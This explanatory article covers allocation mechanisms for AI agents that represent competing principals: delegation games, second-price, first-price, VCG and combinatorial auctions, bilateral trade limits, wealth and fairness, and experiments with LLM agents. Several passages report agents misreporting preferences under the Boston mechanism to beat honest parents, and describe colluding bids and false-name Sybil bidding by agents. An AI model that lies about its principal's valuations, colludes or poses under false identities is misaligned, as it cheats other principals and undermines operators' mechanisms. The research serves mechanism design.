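# Allocation mechanisms for AI agents that act for different people: auctions, preference aggregation, reputation and fairness across cultures

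## Why do AI agents working for different people need allocation rules?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, booking, bidding or negotiating, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals often compete for the same scarce thing, such as a hotel room, a doctor's appointment or an hour on a fast computer, and some rule has to determine who gets it. Economists call such a rule a mechanism, and they have studied mechanisms for decades in auctions, stock exchanges, school admissions and kidney donation. Researchers now apply this theory to AI agents.

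*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, gives a simple example. Two people are each planning a holiday with a personal assistant. Assistant A's user wants to be near the beach, while assistant B's user cares more about public transport. Both assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date through a third agent that handles bookings. The assistants bid, A gives way, and B pays A in a virtual currency for doing so. A can later spend that money on another request that its user cares about more.

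The story ends well for both users because of the payment, but a rule has to determine how large it is and why B should pay A instead of A paying B. The assistants' loyalty can't settle this, because each tries to get the room for its own user, and more loyalty only makes them compete harder. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that aligning one agent in isolation is no longer a realistic goal once that agent meets others with different users.

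Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails to do what its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents do badly together. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it alone and 3 to each car if both take it. The coast road is worth 2 alone and 0 shared. Suppose these scores match the passengers' wishes exactly. The motorway is then the better choice whatever the other car does (6 against 0, or 3 against 2). Both cars therefore take it without disobeying their passengers, and the average score is 3 instead of the 4 they would have got by splitting up.

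The loss can be much larger. Two agents might earn their principals 100 each if both give way and 1 each if neither does. If only one gives way, it earns 0 and the other earns 101. Whatever the other agent does, holding out earns 1 more, so both hold out and each principal gets 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, even with perfectly loyal and competent agents, the shortfall can be arbitrarily close to the full gap between the worst and best conceivable results. The proof shows that such games exist but doesn't estimate how often real agents would face them.

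Perfectly cooperative agents would avoid that waste but would still need a rule. Sourbut and colleagues show that loyal, cooperative agents reach an outcome where no principal can do better without another doing worse. There are usually several outcomes like this, such as giving the room to A's user or to B's, and the choice between them depends on how much weight each user's wishes receive. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) concludes that designers have to align the market through which agents interact as well as the agents themselves.

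### The basic terms, in one example

Two priority slots on a shared computing cluster are free tonight. A trading firm, a clinic and a student each have an agent that needs exactly one slot. A slot is worth 90 dollars to the firm, 60 to the clinic and 20 to the student. As *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out, an operator can measure computing time and withhold it, so a decision about who gets it is easy to enforce.

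The firm, the clinic and the student are the principals. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent, so a hotel chain whose software answers travellers' assistants is a principal too.

A valuation is how much an outcome is worth to a principal. The clinic's valuation of 60 dollars means that it would pay at most 60 dollars for a slot. This figure is private information, known only to the clinic and its agent. The cluster's operator sees three requests, perhaps all marked urgent, and cannot check them. Even the agent may have the figure wrong. Shahidi and colleagues note that people often cannot state their preferences fully, and that agents can misread what they do state. They expect agents to have more trouble representing a house buyer, who cares about dozens of features, than a seller,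 who mostly wants a high price soon. The clinic's preference is relatively easy to state because the value of a computing slot is a single number.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or bid into an allocation and, sometimes, payments. A sign-up sheet for two slots is a mechanism in which people report their names and the first two to sign get the slots.

An allocation is efficient if it gives the highest possible total value, using the participants' own valuations. Giving slots to the firm and the clinic yields a total value of 150 dollars. Giving them to the firm and the student yields 110 dollars, and giving them to the clinic and the student yields 80, so only the first allocation is efficient.

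A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do. Suppose the operator sells the slots to the two highest bidders and charges each of them the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the firm and the clinic win and pay 20 dollars each. The clinic can't gain by lying, because a bid of 30 still wins at a price of 20 and a bid of 10 loses the slot to the student. The student could win by bidding 70, but would then pay 60, the clinic's losing bid, for something worth 20. The price a bidder pays never depends on its own bid, so a dishonest bid can only make it miss a slot worth more than the price or win one worth less. Aldridge's (2026) survey of trading rules, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces this reasoning to the economist William Vickrey, who showed it in 1961 for a sale in which the winner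 pays the second-highest bid.

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another participant's share to their own, counting what each has paid. In the sale just described, the student gets no slot and pays nothing. If the student swapped places with the clinic, they would pay 20 dollars for a slot worth exactly 20 dollars to them, so they have no reason to swap. If the operator had given the winners their slots for free, the student would envy both of them.

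### Six ways to hand out two slots

| Rule | Who gets the slots | Total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The first two agents to ask | 80, 110 or 150, depending on who is quick |
| Posted price | Every agent willing to pay, while slots last | 150 at a price of 40; 90 at a price of 70, with one slot empty |
| Haggling | Whoever strikes a deal | Up to 150; less if talks break down |
| Auction | The two highest bidders | 150 if the bids are honest |
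| Vote | Any two agents that side together | 80, 110 or 150 |
| Reputation ranking | The two agents with the best records | 150 if the student is new and the others have good records |

A posted price works as well as an auction here if the operator sets it between 20 and 60 dollars. But the operator does not know the valuations and has to guess. If the price is too high, a slot stays empty. At 10 dollars, all three agents want a slot, and the operator has to use a queue again.

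First-come, first-served queues work less well for software than for people, because the advantage goes to whoever has bought the most speed. Aldridge describes the work of Budish and colleagues, who found that each trading firm on a first-come exchange must invest in speed or lose to a faster rival, and that once all of them have invested, competition wipes out the gains. A later study of message records from the London Stock Exchange found that such races are frequent, last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading. One remedy is to treat all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous and run an auction among them, though this adds some delay. Of the three principals on the cluster, the trading firm is the most likely to own the fastest connection.

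Haggling can fail even when a deal would help both sides. Say the student already holds a slot and the clinic wants to buy it. Any price between 20 and 60 dollars leaves both better off, and the gain they have to share, the surplus, is 40 dollars. But the student's agent has reason to insist on 55 and the clinic's agent has reason to offer 25, so the deal can collapse. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal while also keeping participation voluntary, giving both sides reason to be honest, and running without an outside subsidy. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, where the valuations are independent and their possible ranges overlap. More skilled negotiators can't get around this limit, because it applies to the bargaining rules.

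A vote ends in a tie. Each agent approves of the two pairings that include its own principal, so every pairing gets two approvals out of three. Any two agents can break the tie by voting together against the third. The clinic and the student can shut out the firm, even though the firm has the most to lose, because all votes count equally. A reputation system avoids the tie by ranking agents on past conduct, such as whether they paid on time or released slots they did not use, but a newcomer has no record to rank.

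### What counts as a good result

Total value is the obvious test, and in the example it favours the auction. But it measures value in dollars, so the student's bid of 20 could mean either that the work can wait or that the student has only 20 dollars. The envy test has the same weakness. The student envies nobody at a price of 20, but might envy the firm for having more money.

A second test is whether agents report honestly. If they can gain by lying, the operator would be maximising the sum of invented figures, so the total value can't be trusted either. Lying also favours the principal whose agent is best at it.

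Checking how the worst-off principal fares on a single evening is of little use, because with three claimants and two slots somebody always goes without. The test becomes useful over many evenings, when winners compensate losers as B compensated A, or when it includes the principals' circumstances outside the mechanism. For example, a night without the cluster may lose the firm some profit, but it may delay the clinic's reading of scans by a day.

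The last test is who can take part. Tomašev and colleagues concede that an auction among agents leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one bidding for them. Early negotiation experiments suggest that people with weaker agents may take part and still do worse. One party can also take part many times under false identities to gain more than its share, for instance by voting ten times. This is called a Sybil attack, and Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make such attacks harder to detect.

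These tests can conflict. If the operator reserves one slot for the student and gives the other to the firm, total value falls from 150 dollars to 110. Economists call this 40-dollar loss the price of fairness, which is the difference between the highest total value available and the total value of the allocation that someone considers fair. Whether 40 dollars is a large loss depends on what one thinks the student is owed.

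### What agents meet in practice in 2026

Companies have spent the past two years writing protocols, shared technical standards through which agents reach services, shop and pay. A survey by Aldridge sorts three of them by function. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets them pay. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, records who an agent is and how it has behaved. Aldridge marks the remaining question, who gets a resource that many agents want, as "Not yet answered" and calls allocation the missing layer of agent commerce. The survey also proposes Aldridge's own matching method, so Aldridge has some interest in finding a gap.

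The shopping standards still support the finding. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a purchase works. A shop publishes a machine-readable profile of the functions it supports, and the agent points to its own profile. The shop's system works out which functions they share. The agent then opens a checkout session for the items it wants and receives a price. The functions range from catalogue search to loyalty schemes and split payments, but none compares one agent's need with another's. Google instructs merchants to check their stock in real time and return an error if an item is no longer available. The shopper then sees a message such as "Try another option or check back later."

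The rival Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta, works in much the same way. Its guide for sellers leaves prices and inventory to the seller. In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the request that opens a purchase has fields for the buyer, the items and the delivery address, but none for a bid or for how badly the buyer needs the items.

Both standards therefore amount to selling at a posted price, first come, first served. The first holiday assistant to complete the checkout gets the room and the other gets an error message, even if the other user wanted it more. Hotels may still get a different rule. Google is extending its Universal Commerce Protocol to lodging and promises instant room bookings, but in August 2026 the documentation still listed the detailed specifications as coming soon.

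Other standards address related problems. The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and the software company Sierra lead, sets permission levels for agents. In its hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, an agent may see reservations once its user has signed in, and it may book with the user's approval. These permissions protect the user from the agent, but they don't determine which of two approved agents gets a room they both want. Agent2Agent, a standard for delegating work between agents, would let the two communicate. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), it lets agents advertise what they can do while keeping their plans, tools and prompts hidden. Valuations can also stay private under such a standard, so an allocation rule built on it would have to rely on reports that nobody can verify.

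Online advertising is the big exception, and has been for a long time. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When someone opens a web page, an exchange announces the advertising space, programs acting for different advertisers decide what to bid, and the exchange picks a winner, who typically pays the second-highest bid. The whole process takes under 100 milliseconds. But these programs bid on only one kind of good, for businesses with advertising budgets, whereas a household's assistant has to weigh a holiday against a dentist's appointment.

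Few agents compete with one another so far. Rijo counted just 26 sites that had adopted Google's protocol by September 2026. Pressure on queues will grow with adoption, because agents can make requests with almost no effort. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026 and keeps many negotiations going at once. They also cite the job market, where easily produced AI-written applications can flood employers and make the right candidate harder to find. Each applicant gains by sending more, even though the combined volume overloads the hiring process.

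Tomašev and colleagues call the markets in which agents trade with one another a virtual agent economy, or "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by whether people designed them or they grew without a design, and by how easily events inside them spill over into the ordinary economy. They expect the default to be an undesigned economy that spills over easily, and they cite the flash crash of 2010 as a warning. In that crash, share prices fell suddenly, and high-speed trading programs at least made the fall worse. They propose instead a designed market in which agents bid for shared resources in their own currency, possibly with the same starting amount for every user, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The separate currency would also act as a partial barrier against financial trouble. The barrier would be only partial because agents have to deal with people and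 ordinary businesses, who want ordinary money, so some exchange between the two currencies would be needed. Tomašev and colleagues want human oversight of that exchange.

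## How does an auction decide between competing agents?

Auctions suit agents with competing principals because some auctions are strategy-proof. The simplest auction sells a single item. Suppose the computing cluster has only one free priority slot, and the firm, the clinic and the student still value it at 90, 60 and 20 dollars.

### One item at the second-highest price

In a second-price auction, every agent submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid honestly, the firm gets the slot for 60 dollars.

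To see why honesty pays, take the clinic's agent and call the highest rival bid h. The agent has to bid without knowing h.

- If h is below 60, an honest bid wins and the clinic gains 60 − h. Any other bid above h wins at the same price, and any bid below h forfeits the gain.
- If h is above 60, an honest bid loses and the clinic gains nothing. Any other bid below h also loses, and a bid above h wins a slot worth 60 at a higher price.
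- If h is exactly 60, the clinic gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

An honest bid is therefore never worse than any other bid, and it is sometimes better. Vickrey pointed out in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that bidders only have to work out what the item is worth to them, and can skip studying the market. An AI agent in such an auction does not need to model its rivals, provided that the bidders do not collude. An ordinary auction with rising bids has about the same result, because the clinic drops out at 60.

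Charging the third-highest bid would not improve matters. The clinic could then bid 95, beat the firm and pay only the student's 20 dollars.

The winner has to trust the seller, because the cluster's operator could invent a bid of 89 dollars and charge the firm that amount. Vickrey knew of such fake bidders, or "shills", and suggested that a trustworthy third party collect all the bids and hand them over together. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites a study by Chen and colleagues, who found that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills.

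### When winners pay their own bids

In a first-price auction, the winner pays what it bid. An agent that bids its full valuation gains nothing even if it wins, so agents bid less than their valuations, which economists call shading. How much an agent should shade its bid depends on what its rivals are likely to do.

Vickrey solved a standard case in which n bidders have independent valuations, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its strategy alone, each bids (n − 1)/n of its valuation.

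The two-bidder case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, and the rival always bids half its valuation. The rival's bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 50 dollars, so a bid of b wins with probability b/50. A bidder with valuation v expects to gain (v − b) × b/50, which is largest when b is half of v, so bidding half is the best reply to a rival who does the same. More rivals make a low bid riskier, so the fraction rises to two-thirds with three bidders and nine-tenths with ten.

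For the cluster, the formula for three bidders gives bids of 60 dollars from the firm, 40 from the clinic and about 13 from the student. The firm wins and pays 60, the same as under the second-price rule. The exact match is a coincidence of these figures, but Vickrey showed that both rules give the same average price in this symmetrical setting, so a seller loses nothing on average by charging the second-highest bid.

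The two rules can produce different winners when bidders are unalike or misjudge one another. Suppose the firm's agent expects one rival and bids 45 dollars, while the clinic's agent expects ten rivals and bids about 55. The clinic wins, and the value of the allocation falls from 90 dollars to 60. A first-price auction thus favours principals whose agents predict other bidders well. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents shade their bids as the formula predicts.

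### Several items: the VCG rule

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea to any number of items. Each agent reports how much it values each possible share. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = A − B

A is the highest total value the other agents could get if this agent were absent, and B is the total value they get in the chosen allocation. The calculation for two free slots follows.

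| Agent | A: others' best total without it | B: others' total with it | Payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 80 (clinic and student) | 60 (clinic) | 20 |
| Clinic | 110 (firm and student) | 90 (firm) | 20 |
| Student | 150 (firm and clinic) | 150 (firm and clinic) | 0 |

The winners and prices are the same as when the operator charges the highest losing bid. Each winner pays 20 because the student would have had a slot worth 20 if that winner were absent.

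The formula also gives agents a reason to be honest. The clinic's net gain is its own value plus B minus A, and its report cannot change A. The clinic therefore wants the operator to maximise the clinic's true value plus the others' reported values, which the operator does if the clinic reports honestly. Ausubel and Milgrom set out this proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, along with a stronger result. Under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism of this kind that makes honesty the best strategy whatever others do, always finds the efficient allocation, and involves no payments to or from losers.

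However, agents sometimes arrive at different times. *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of one hockey ticket for sale on Monday and another on Tuesday. Two buyers, who value a ticket at 1,000 and 900 dollars, can buy on either day, and a third, who values it at 400, arrives on Tuesday. If the seller runs two separate second-price auctions, the 1,000-dollar buyer wins on Monday and pays 900, but would have paid only 400 by waiting a day. The seller can fix this by charging each winner the lowest bid that would have won a ticket at any time while that winner was present, which is 400 for both. Buyers then do best by reporting truthfully again, as long as they cannot claim to have arrived earlier than they did and the seller holds each ticket until the buyer's stated deadline.

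### When an agent needs two things together

Suppose the clinic's job now needs both a slot and a licence for a medical data set. The clinic values the pair at 60 dollars and either one alone at nothing. One slot and one licence are for sale. Tonight the firm would pay 35 dollars for the slot, and a university laboratory would pay 45 dollars for the licence.

If the operator sells the items one after the other, the clinic can end up paying more for the pair than it is worth. Suppose the clinic bids 40 dollars for the slot and wins it at 35. The 35 dollars is already spent and the slot is useless by itself, so it is now worth paying up to 60 for the licence. The clinic outbids the laboratory at 45 and has spent 80 dollars on a pair worth 60. It loses 20 dollars, but it would have lost 35 by giving up after the slot. An agent that foresees this danger may bid too cautiously and miss a pair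 that it should have won.

A combinatorial auction avoids the problem by accepting bids on bundles. The clinic bids 60 dollars for the pair and nothing for either item alone. The firm and the laboratory together offer 80, so the operator gives the items to them and the clinic pays nothing. If the laboratory had offered only 20, the clinic would have won the pair and paid 55 under VCG.

This flexibility requires more computation. Ten items can form 1,023 bundles, and thirty can form more than a billion, so agents cannot report a value for each. The operator also has to find the most valuable set of bids that do not overlap. According to *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026), this problem is NP-hard even if every bidder wants just one bundle, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A simple shortcut can miss the best allocation. If the operator in the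 example accepted the highest bid first, then the next highest that still fit, the clinic would get both items for a value of 60, although another allocation is worth 80.

Moderately sized auctions are still feasible. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) notes that the computation needed in practice depends on how many valid bundles remain after the operator has ruled some out, and recommends its method for uses such as packages of radio spectrum. The method in *Learning Structural Hardness* predicts from an auction's structure how badly the shortcut will do and sends the hard cases to a stronger solver. On a mixed set of test auctions, it came within 0.51% of the best possible total. But the argument that agents should bid honestly under VCG assumes that the operator finds the true maximum. Parkes and colleagues warn that approximate solutions reopen the question of whether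 agents have an incentive to be honest.

### Where VCG breaks down

Computational difficulty only partly explains why VCG is rare. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that public authorities have used other combinatorial auctions to buy school milk in Chile and bus services in London. They place more emphasis on VCG's other weaknesses, starting with low revenue.

In the slot-and-licence auction, the firm pays 60 − 45 = 15 dollars and the laboratory pays 60 − 35 = 25. The operator collects 40 dollars for two items for which the clinic offered 60. Revenue can fall to zero. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, one bidder offers 2 billion dollars for a pair of spectrum licences, and two others offer 2 billion each for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing, because removing either of them would not raise the value available to the rest. If one of them had not bid, the government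 would have earned 2 billion.

Bidders who would otherwise lose can exploit this by colluding. Suppose the two single bidders each value a licence at only half a billion, so the pair should go to the first bidder. If both bid 2 billion, they win and pay nothing, and the total value is 1 billion instead of 2 billion. AI agents that can message each other could agree on such bids before the auction.

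A single bidder can use a similar trick by bidding under false names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example. One bidder values each of two items at $7 and the pair at $14. A rival wants only the pair and bids $12. Under its own name, the first bidder wins both items and pays $12. If it enters as two people who each bid $7 for one item, each pays 12 − 7 = $5, for a total of $10.

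Changing the payments cannot remove the problem entirely. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no combinatorial auction can be efficient in every case and also make honest bidding under one name the best policy. Their proof works by contradiction, and the same figures illustrate it:

1. Suppose such an auction exists, and two separate bidders each offer 7 for a different item against a rival's 12 for the pair. Either of them would still win with a bid just above 5, so the auction can charge each of them no more than about 5.
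2. A single bidder who values the pair at 14 could pose as those two people. To remove the temptation, the auction must sell that bidder the pair for about 10 at most.
3. Now take a bidder who values each item at 5.50, or 11 for the pair. The rival's 12 should win. But this bidder can pretend to value the pair at 14, get it for about 10 and gain about 1 dollar. Honesty is not the best policy after all.

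The operator must therefore check identities, accept some inefficiency or restrict what agents may bid for. A restriction can be enough. Ausubel and Milgrom show that low revenue of this kind, profitable joint bids by losers and false-name bidding all disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never reduces the bidder's demand for another. The original auction of two slots avoids these problems because each agent needs only one slot, but admitting even one agent that needs a bundle can bring them back.

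Even without such bundles, a spending limit can also make a bidder's best bid depend on what its rivals bid. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, a bidder values two licences at 1 billion dollars each but can bid at most 1.2 billion in total. A second bidder offers 0.8 billion for one licence. If a third bidder stays out, the first wins both licences only by bidding less than 0.4 billion for a single licence. If the third offers 1.1 billion for one licence, the first must bid more than 0.8 billion for a single licence to win even one. An assistant whose user has set a spending cap could face the same difficulty.

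VCG can also look unfair. Ausubel and Milgrom describe two bidders who each offer 12 for one of two identical items and each win one. One pays 8 and the other pays 1, because they made different offers for both items together.

### Two agents who trade

So far the seller has had no private valuation. The problem is harder when the seller has one, as when the student already holds a slot that the clinic wants to buy.

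Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove a limit on haggling. When valuations vary continuously, no unsubsidized mechanism can make trade efficient, give both sides a reason to be honest, and keep participation voluntary. This holds even for agents that haggle over dozens of messages. They reason that a mediator could ask both sides for their valuations, work out how each would have haggled, and impose the same result. Since no such mediator can meet all three conditions, no haggling procedure can be fully efficient either.

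VCG meets all three conditions but needs the subsidy. The clinic would pay 20 dollars, the student's valuation, and the student would receive 60, the clinic's valuation, so someone else would have to supply the other 40. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the smallest sufficient subsidy averages about 17 dollars per negotiation, as much as the two sides together gain on average from efficient trading.

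Without a subsidy, the best mechanism in that setting completes a deal only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25 dollars. The two sides can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a student who values the slot at 20 asks for about 38 dollars and a clinic that values it at 60 offers about 48, so they trade at about 43. A clinic that values it at 40 would offer only 35, so a deal worth 20 dollars would fail. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84% of the possible gain.

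Trade can still be efficient when the theorem's assumptions do not hold. If the student's valuation can only be 10 or 40 and the clinic's only 0 or 30, a fixed price of 20 allows every worthwhile deal. For larger markets, Aldridge describes a rule that keeps bidders honest and needs no subsidy, but gives up at most one trade, the least valuable. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price between two parties can secure at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

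In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) applies the theorem to negotiations over building renovation, where agents may represent owners and occupants with conflicting interests. Ghoroghi argues that some policy goals for these negotiations cannot be achieved together, so the useful question is which one to relax and what would be lost by doing so.

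### Does the highest bid show the greatest need?

All these results measure value by what a principal would pay. That amount depends on both how much a person would benefit and how wealthy the person is, a distinction Huesmann and Wambach (2025) draw in *When Money Shouldn't Buy*. The distinction could change who gets the slots on the cluster. Suppose an extra dollar matters five times as much to the student as to the firm or the clinic. In the firm's dollars, a slot is then worth 100 to the student, more than to either of the others, so the firm and the student should get the slots, for a total of 190 instead of 150. If the student bids 20 only because the work can wait, the auction's allocation is right, but the operator cannot tell why the student bid so little.

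Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, model this uncertainty by assuming that people privately know both how much they value a good and how much money matters to them. A planner then has to trade efficiency against redistribution. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, found that prices are better at reaching the neediest when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal, while rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal. A student and a trading firm have very unequal incomes, which favours rationing, but the urgency of their computing jobs may vary just as much, which would favour prices.

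Economists traditionally reply that the market should allocate goods and money should be redistributed separately. For example, if the clinic takes the slot and pays the student 30 dollars, both are better off than if the operator had given the slot to the student, because the student gets more than the slot was worth to them and the clinic still gains 30 dollars. Giving the student cash also helps to show why their bid was low. If they receive 100 dollars and then bid 70, they were probably short of money. If they spend the cash on rent and still bid 20, they had a better use for the money than a slot.

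The reply depends on somebody making the payment, and the auction's own revenue is a poor source. Suppose the operator shares its 40 dollars equally among the three principals, about 13 dollars each. The student now has a reason to bid 59 dollars instead of 20. That bid still loses, but it raises the price each winner pays to 59 dollars and the student's share of the revenue to about 39 dollars. The money has to come from a source that the bids cannot affect, such as income tax.

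Atkinson and Stiglitz gave the reply its formal basis in 1976. They showed that income tax can do all the redistributing if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences meet a technical condition. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extend the result to people who also differ in what they want, but only under three further conditions:

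- Among people with the same earning ability, an extra dollar matters equally whatever they want to buy.
- Society's concern for a person depends only on that person's earning ability.
- What people want is statistically unrelated to their earning ability.

The student could fail the first condition. After paying for food, a student with an urgent computing job may have only 20 dollars left, so an extra dollar matters more to them than to an equally poor student without such a job. Income tax treats the two students alike because it depends only on income. Doligalski and colleagues show that when any of the conditions fails, the best policy can combine income tax with intervention in the market. In their model of people close to subsistence, the planner subsidises small purchases of the good and taxes large ones. On the cluster, this would mean a cheap first hour and a surcharge for heavy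 users. They derive the exact policy from a simplified model with only two levels of earning ability, so it can guide the direction of policy but not the size of the subsidy.

The operator of a computing cluster does not set income tax, but it could take money out of the allocation, for example by holding a lottery. Huesmann and Wambach examine when banning payments is the right way to keep access from depending on wealth. They find that a ban has no drawback for this purpose when wealth is very unequal, because allowing payments would not make any additional wealth-independent allocation possible. When wealth is more equal, a price can sometimes separate people by need. A price of 40 dollars would do so on the cluster if every student with an urgent job would pay it and no firm with a trivial job would, which seems unlikely.

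Even an operator who knew everyone's wealth would have limited options. Huesmann and Wambach show that, for a single item and benefits that vary continuously between people, the only way to allocate efficiently and independently of wealth is equivalent to equalising wealth and then using prices. Auctions with equal tokens do part of this by equalising budgets within the auction. Neither tokens nor a ban would stop the firm from renting computing time elsewhere, which the student may be unable to afford.

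## Do AI agents behave as auction and matching theory assumes?

The proofs about honest bidding show how a bidder can get the most for itself. They assume a bidder that understands the rules, knows its valuation and acts on both. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether AI agents fit this description, mostly with large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers usually wrote a valuation into each agent's instructions so that they could compare it with the agent's bid.

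### Honest bids in a sealed auction

For a single item, the VCG rule is a second-price auction, in which no bid does better than an honest one. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this auction with three bidders whose valuations were, for example, 40, 65 and 90. If all three bid honestly, the bidder who values the item at 90 wins and pays the second-highest bid, 65. They ran 30 auctions with each of two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout.

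With both models, the right bidder won all 30 auctions. The winning Scout agent bid exactly 90 every time, but the winning Llama 3.1 agent did so only once. Its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged 0.93 below 90.

These errors cost nothing in the experiment, but against a rival bid close to 90, the agents could have lost the auction or won it at a loss. An operator who checked only whether the right bidder won would not have noticed the errors. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could change how its agents bid just by switching to another model, and the protocol would show no sign of the change.

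Thirty auctions with each of two related models are not enough to establish how common either behaviour is. In a first run, the researchers' software also read the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last, which made Scout look less honest than it was.

### Matching without money

Some goods, such as school places, have no price. Agents rank them instead of bidding, and a matching rule assigns them.

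Suppose three parents, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each have an agent looking for a nursery place. Three nurseries, North, South and East, have one place each. Ana and Ben like North best, then South, then East. Cleo likes South best, then North, then East. North gives priority to Ana, then Ben, then Cleo. South gives priority to Ben, then Cleo, then Ana. East takes anyone.

Deferred acceptance, a rule that Gale and Shapley proposed, works as follows if all three agents report honestly:

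1. Each agent applies to its first choice. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Cleo applies to South.
2. Each nursery provisionally holds the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others. North holds Ana and rejects Ben, while South holds Cleo.
3. Rejected applicants try their next choice, and a nursery can drop the applicant it holds for one with higher priority. Ben applies to South, which drops Cleo.
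4. The process continues until everyone has a place. Cleo tries North, which keeps Ana, and then gets East.

Ana ends up at North, Ben at South and Cleo at East. Economists call this result stable, because no parent and nursery would both prefer each other to what they have. The rule is also strategy-proof for the parents, meaning that none of them can get a better place by misstating their preferences. Ben loses nothing by trying North first, because South can still drop Cleo later to take him.

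The Boston mechanism, which Boston once used for its public schools, makes each acceptance final immediately. North takes Ana and South takes Cleo in the first round. Ben has priority over Cleo at South, but the place is already taken, so he gets East. If Ben's agent had falsely ranked South first, he would have got the place instead of Cleo. The rule therefore penalises parents whose agents report honestly.

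Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested both rules and three others. Random serial dictatorship has applicants choose in a random order, top trading cycles lets them trade priorities, and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels priority claims that block others without helping the applicant who holds them. In each trial, five agents competed for five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get it a better place. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers ran 100 trials of every combination of rule, model, set of preferences and story.

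| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | No | Lowest of the five | Many misreport |

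The two rows on deferred acceptance give the fairest comparison, because the AI agents and the people received the same instructions and preferences. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

Under the Boston mechanism, many AI agents lied about their preferences, and lying often got them a better place than they would have had if everyone had been honest. People misreport under this rule too, but in an earlier experiment they often failed to find the best lie even after practice. Parents whose agents find the best lie would gain at the expense of parents who state their true preferences. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of AI agents may need stricter strategy-proofness than markets of people.

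Whether a rule is strategy-proof does not fully explain how honest the agents were. Gemini agents were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can benefit an agent, than under top trading cycles, where it cannot. GPT agents showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that agents may misunderstand complicated rules or reason too much about them. Lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule often backfired.

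Some of the agents' honesty may come from textbooks, because their reasoning sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy when the instructions contained neither. An agent might therefore do worse under a new rule that nobody has written about. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their rules so that models can draw on them.

The matching rules still did better than letting the agents negotiate on their own. Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60% when the agents negotiated in free text with randomly assigned partners.

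### When preferences change with the prompt

Hoshino and colleagues presented the same matching problem as three stories, about jobs, high schools and nurseries. Under three of the rules, GPT agents reported their preferences less honestly in the job-market story, although their assigned preferences and the rules were the same in all three.

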